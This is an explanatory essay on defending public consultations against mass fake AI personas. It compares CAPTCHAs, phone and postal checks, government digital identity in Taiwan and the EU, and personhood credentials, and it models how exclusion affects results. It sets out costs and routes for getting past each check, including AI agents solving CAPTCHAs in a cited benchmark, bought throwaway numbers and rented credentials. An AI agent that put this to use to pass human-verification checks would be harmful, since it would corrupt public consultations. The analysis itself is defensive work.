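The table lists the usual checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The second column shows what an operator would need for 5,000 false entries.

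| Check | For 5,000 false entries | For one citizen | Can an AI agent pass alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Software, or under $50 for human solvers | Some seconds and good eyesight | Often |
| Limit per IP address | Many internet connections | Nothing, unless she shares a connection | Yes, given the connections |
| Confirmed email | 5,000 addresses | An email address | Yes |
| Confirmed phone | About $400 to $1,500 | A phone, and giving out its number | Yes, with bought numbers |
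| Code sent by post | 5,000 postal addresses | A stable address and a few days' wait | No |
| Government digital identity | 5,000 people's credentials | An official card or app, and a PIN | Only with somebody's credentials |
| Personhood credential | 5,000 people's credentials, if there is one issuer | Enrolment and a device | Only with somebody's credentials |

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA, from distorted text to sliding puzzles. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the CAPTCHAs on clean pages, 79% on cluttered pages and 62% of the harder versions. Some tests also checked whether the model's clicks and drags were consistent with working through the puzzle. On those tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24%.

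Song and colleagues conclude that agents are not yet reliable substitutes for humans at solving CAPTCHAs, but an operator of AI personas can retry after each failure. At a 45% success rate, an agent needs 2.2 attempts on average, so 5,000 entries would take about 11,000 attempts. Newer models than those tested probably need fewer. Commercial CAPTCHA services also check signals that the benchmark did not reproduce, so they may block more agents than these figures suggest.

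An operator can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) report in *Personhood credentials* that software can pass each CAPTCHA to a human worker for a fraction of a cent, and that many websites use CAPTCHAs to make abuse unprofitable rather than impossible. This works against a spammer who hopes to earn a tenth of a cent per message, but hardly against a company that could gain or lose millions of dollars from a rule.

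Phone checks cost only slightly more to beat. Many websites text a code to a new user's phone, and a market has developed for throwaway numbers that receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, tracked daily prices for these numbers across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The average price was 8 US cents for Facebook and 10 for X, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025). Numbers typically cost less than 30 cents, and one of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

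The University of Cambridge reports that US and UK phone numbers are almost as cheap as Russian ones, while Japanese and Australian numbers are expensive because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. The strength of a phone check therefore depends largely on the rules for selling SIM cards. A council in Osaka that accepted only Japanese numbers would be better protected than one in Leeds that accepted only British numbers.

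A social media login is no stronger than the check behind the account. PDIS, the Taiwanese government's digital team, wrote in *Questions about vTaiwan, JOIN and Pol.is* that it usually required people to log in to Polis through social media or email before they commented. This discourages casual repeat voting, but an operator could pay about 10 cents a voter to get around it.

Consultation organisers also need to know whether a respondent lives in the area. One practitioner quoted by Planning Magazine suggests asking for a ZIP code or a question about the person's stake, such as whether she cycles regularly. Another favours such light checks because people may stay away if they fear a data leak. Both questions help to sort honest answers but do not stop personas, since a language model can supply a plausible ZIP code and claim to cycle. A code sent by post, like the letters that invite people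 to a citizens' assembly, is much harder to obtain, but it also shuts out residents without a stable address.

Asking people to upload a photo of their ID is a weaker check than it looks. According to Adler and colleagues, by 2024 AI tools could produce a realistic picture of a person holding a driving licence, and criminals could buy photos of real people holding passports. A passport's chip is better evidence because it carries a digital signature that software can check and AI cannot forge.

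### Government identity in Taiwan and the EU

Taiwan uses identity checks for some of its public votes. The Presidential Hackathon's *民眾票選操作說明手冊* (2026), the voting guide for a government innovation contest, told people to register on the participation website Join and verify their identity there before voting in September 2026. Each voter had 99 points. One vote for a project used 1 point, two used 4 and three used 9, so giving one project many votes used up points quickly.

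This voting rule makes duplicate accounts especially useful. A voter who wants to give one project nine votes must use 81 of her 99 points. Someone with nine accounts can give it nine votes using only 9 points in total, or 81 votes by casting nine from each account.

Referendum petitions in Taiwan have a stricter system. In July 2025 a civic group began the first petition to use electronic signing, which needed 293,228 signatures. Cofacts' *民團提廢憲訴法修法公投首採電子連署 門檻逾29萬份* quotes a news agency report that signing took under two minutes for people used to computers and to the Citizen Digital Certificate, an official ID card for online use. A screenshot on Cofacts shows that the login page required a national ID number and the card's PIN.

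An operator who wanted 5,000 false signatures would need 5,000 citizens' cards and PINs. But honest signers also needed the physical card, a computer and a card reader, according to a newspaper report quoted by Cofacts. The same report describes a wave of people applying for the card, so evidently many likely supporters did not have one. Signers also had to enter their ID numbers, so they were not anonymous. Two of the group's other petitions sought to repeal rules that people proposing or signing a recall must attach a photocopy of their ID, which is a weaker identity check than the one the petitions' own signers had to pass.

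A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents, by the end of 2026. A user can prove one fact from a document, such as her age or place of residence, without showing the rest. A city could therefore confirm that a respondent lives there without learning her name. Using the wallet is voluntary, and the regulation forbids disadvantaging people who don't use it, so a city would also have to offer another way to take part.

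Taiwan is also developing a wallet. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs reports issuing more than 400 credentials at a civic technology conference in May 2026. This was a useful trial, but a national consultation would need far more credentials.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is one real person, without saying who. Adler and colleagues set two requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can use it to trace or connect what the person does on different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. They leave the design open but sketch one that would work as follows:

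1. A resident, Ana, enrols once with an issuer, for example by showing her passport. Her phone creates a pair of linked numbers, a secret key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list. The issuer notes that somebody has used this passport to enrol, but not which key belongs to it.
2. When Ana opens a consultation, her phone proves that it holds a secret key matching some public key on the list. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The consultation learns that she has a valid credential, but not which one.
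3. Her phone also computes a pseudonym from her secret key and the name of the consultation.
4. The consultation stores the pseudonym with her answer.
5. The credential expires after a while, or Ana has to show that she still controls it, which limits the use of stolen ones.

The pseudonym can be written as

n = f(s, c)

where s is the secret key, c identifies the consultation, and f is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. If Ana returns to the same consultation, s and c are the same, so n is the same and the software notices the second entry. In another consultation, c is different and so is n, and nobody can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to one person. Her phone must also prove that it computed n from a key on the list, or she could send a new random number each time.

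If a city uses the same value of c for all its consultations, it can connect Ana's views on parking with her views on policing. A separate value for each consultation prevents this. If Ana's credential expires during a consultation and the replacement has a new secret key, she will get a new pseudonym and can answer again.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people who distrust the government or do not want their irises scanned have an alternative. But one person can then hold several credentials. If a consultation accepts three issuers, an operator needs only 1,667 people to submit 5,000 entries. That is still far better than a phone check, which would let one person submit all 5,000.

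Forums could also use credentials to limit the number of AI delegates. Each agent would prove that it acts for a credential holder, and the forum would admit one agent per holder. On Moltbook, this rule would have limited the 17,000 owners to 17,000 agents.

### Rented credentials and borrowed words

People can sell or lend their credentials, and thieves can steal them. If renting a credential cost $20, an operator would pay $100,000 for 5,000 entries, compared with about $500 for phone numbers at 10 cents each, and would need 5,000 people to keep quiet. This would deter many large campaigns. But many consultations are small, like the US tax dockets that drew 11 comments or fewer, and a dozen rented credentials would cost $240.

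A credential also doesn't show who wrote a submission. If 20,000 residents each use their own credentials to submit a campaign firm's letter, every submission is valid, as it should be if they agree with the letter. Checking credentials wouldn't stop verified members from coordinating their votes or arguments either.

Personhood credentials also don't confirm a participant's name or place of residence, which consultations often need. Someone could use a valid credential to submit one false comment under a state senator's name. A forum can establish residence by asking for a second credential. Government identity checks can establish both name and residence, but participants then lose their anonymity or at least disclose more about themselves.

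A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for its own use, as Adler and colleagues warn. This is a problem when a government issues the credentials, runs the consultation and wants a particular answer. Outsiders could compare the number of keys on the list with the number of adults in the country, but a few thousand extra keys would be easy to hide if many adults had never enrolled.

### Losing citizens along with the fakes

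Suppose 10,000 people answer a consultation on night buses, and 60% support the plan. An operator adds 5,000 fake participants opposing it, so measured support falls to 6,000 out of 15,000, or 40%. Strict verification would remove every fake but also lose 25% of supporters and 10% of opponents. Supporters might drop out more often because many are young, work nights or have no card reader. The table also includes a phone check that stops half the fakes and loses 5% of supporters and 2% of opponents.

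| | Supporters | Opponents | Fakes | Measured support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 6,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 40% |
| Phone check | 5,700 | 3,920 | 2,500 | 47% |
| Strict verification | 4,500 | 3,600 | 0 | 56% |
| All real people, no fakes | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 60% |

Strict verification gives by far the best result here and restores the correct majority, but it excludes 1,900 real people. It also lowers measured support to 56%, as 800 fakes would with no check. With fewer than 800 fakes, the council would therefore get a more accurate percentage by leaving the consultation open.

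Verification changes the measured level of support if supporters and opponents drop out at different rates. In a consultation of 10,000 real people, 6,000 of whom support a proposal, losing 25% of each group would remove 2,500 people but leave measured support at 60%. If verification instead lost 40% of supporters and 10% of opponents, 3,600 people would remain on each side, and the majority would disappear even though none of the participants were fake.

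A council rarely knows how many fake participants to expect, but it can measure beforehand how many real residents would fail or give up on identity verification. It could ask a few hundred randomly chosen residents in person for their views on a plan, have them try the verification system, and record who doesn't finish. If the plan's supporters fail more often than others, the council needs to give them an easier way to verify, such as a library desk where staff check documents and help people enrol.

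Making verification optional and publishing separate results for verified and unverified participants would avoid turning people away, but it would not recover the lost opinions. In this example, verified support would be 56%. The unverified group would contain 1,500 supporters, 400 real opponents and 5,000 fake ones, so its measured support would be 22%, although 79% of its real members support the plan. The gap between the two results would give the council a reason to investigate, but the council could not tell from the gap which group to believe, because people who avoid verification may really hold different views.

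### Privacy, exclusion and anonymous speech

Identity checks can expose people who criticise the authorities. A database linking names to opinions about the police could leak, or the police could ask for it. Personhood credentials are designed so that no such database exists. But a website can still track a user's IP address and browser, and a comment about an incident at a named clinic may reveal its author. Most people also cannot check the cryptography. Adler and colleagues say it is an open question how users could confirm that an issuer keeps its privacy promises, and they suggest audits and published software as partial answers.

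Exclusion is harder to fix with better design. Adler and colleagues cite figures showing that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no digital identity for online transactions. Biometrics or vouching by acquaintances could enrol some of them, although vouching may let someone with several separate social circles collect several credentials. In a wealthy country, the more likely problem is that residents who have passports give up partway through the online process. Staff at a desk would probably help them more than another credential issuer would.

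The US Supreme Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent" in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*. Requiring people to identify themselves would silence some who have good reason to stay anonymous. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT seeks input on mandatory social media ID verification* (2026) describes a draft rule in the Philippines that would tie every social media account to a verifiable person or organisation, to deter people from hiding behind "total anonymity" and help the police identify offenders. Rights groups had criticised a similar measure that the then president rejected in 2022, according to Watchmen Daily Journal's *No more alter accounts?* (2026).

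Personhood credentials answer much of this objection, because they limit the number of entries without revealing names. The Philippine proposal, by contrast, aims to make each account traceable. But a dissident may not trust a personhood credential from the government she criticises, and a hostile government could refuse to issue her one. Once credentials are common, readers may also dismiss anyone who speaks without one.

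Public bodies can reduce this pressure by requiring credentials only from people they count in published figures. According to Planning Magazine, the South Coast air district in California is considering human verification for all submissions. That would be stricter than necessary. If a factory worker reports anonymously that her employer dumps waste at night, for example, the agency can check by testing the water and does not need to count her.
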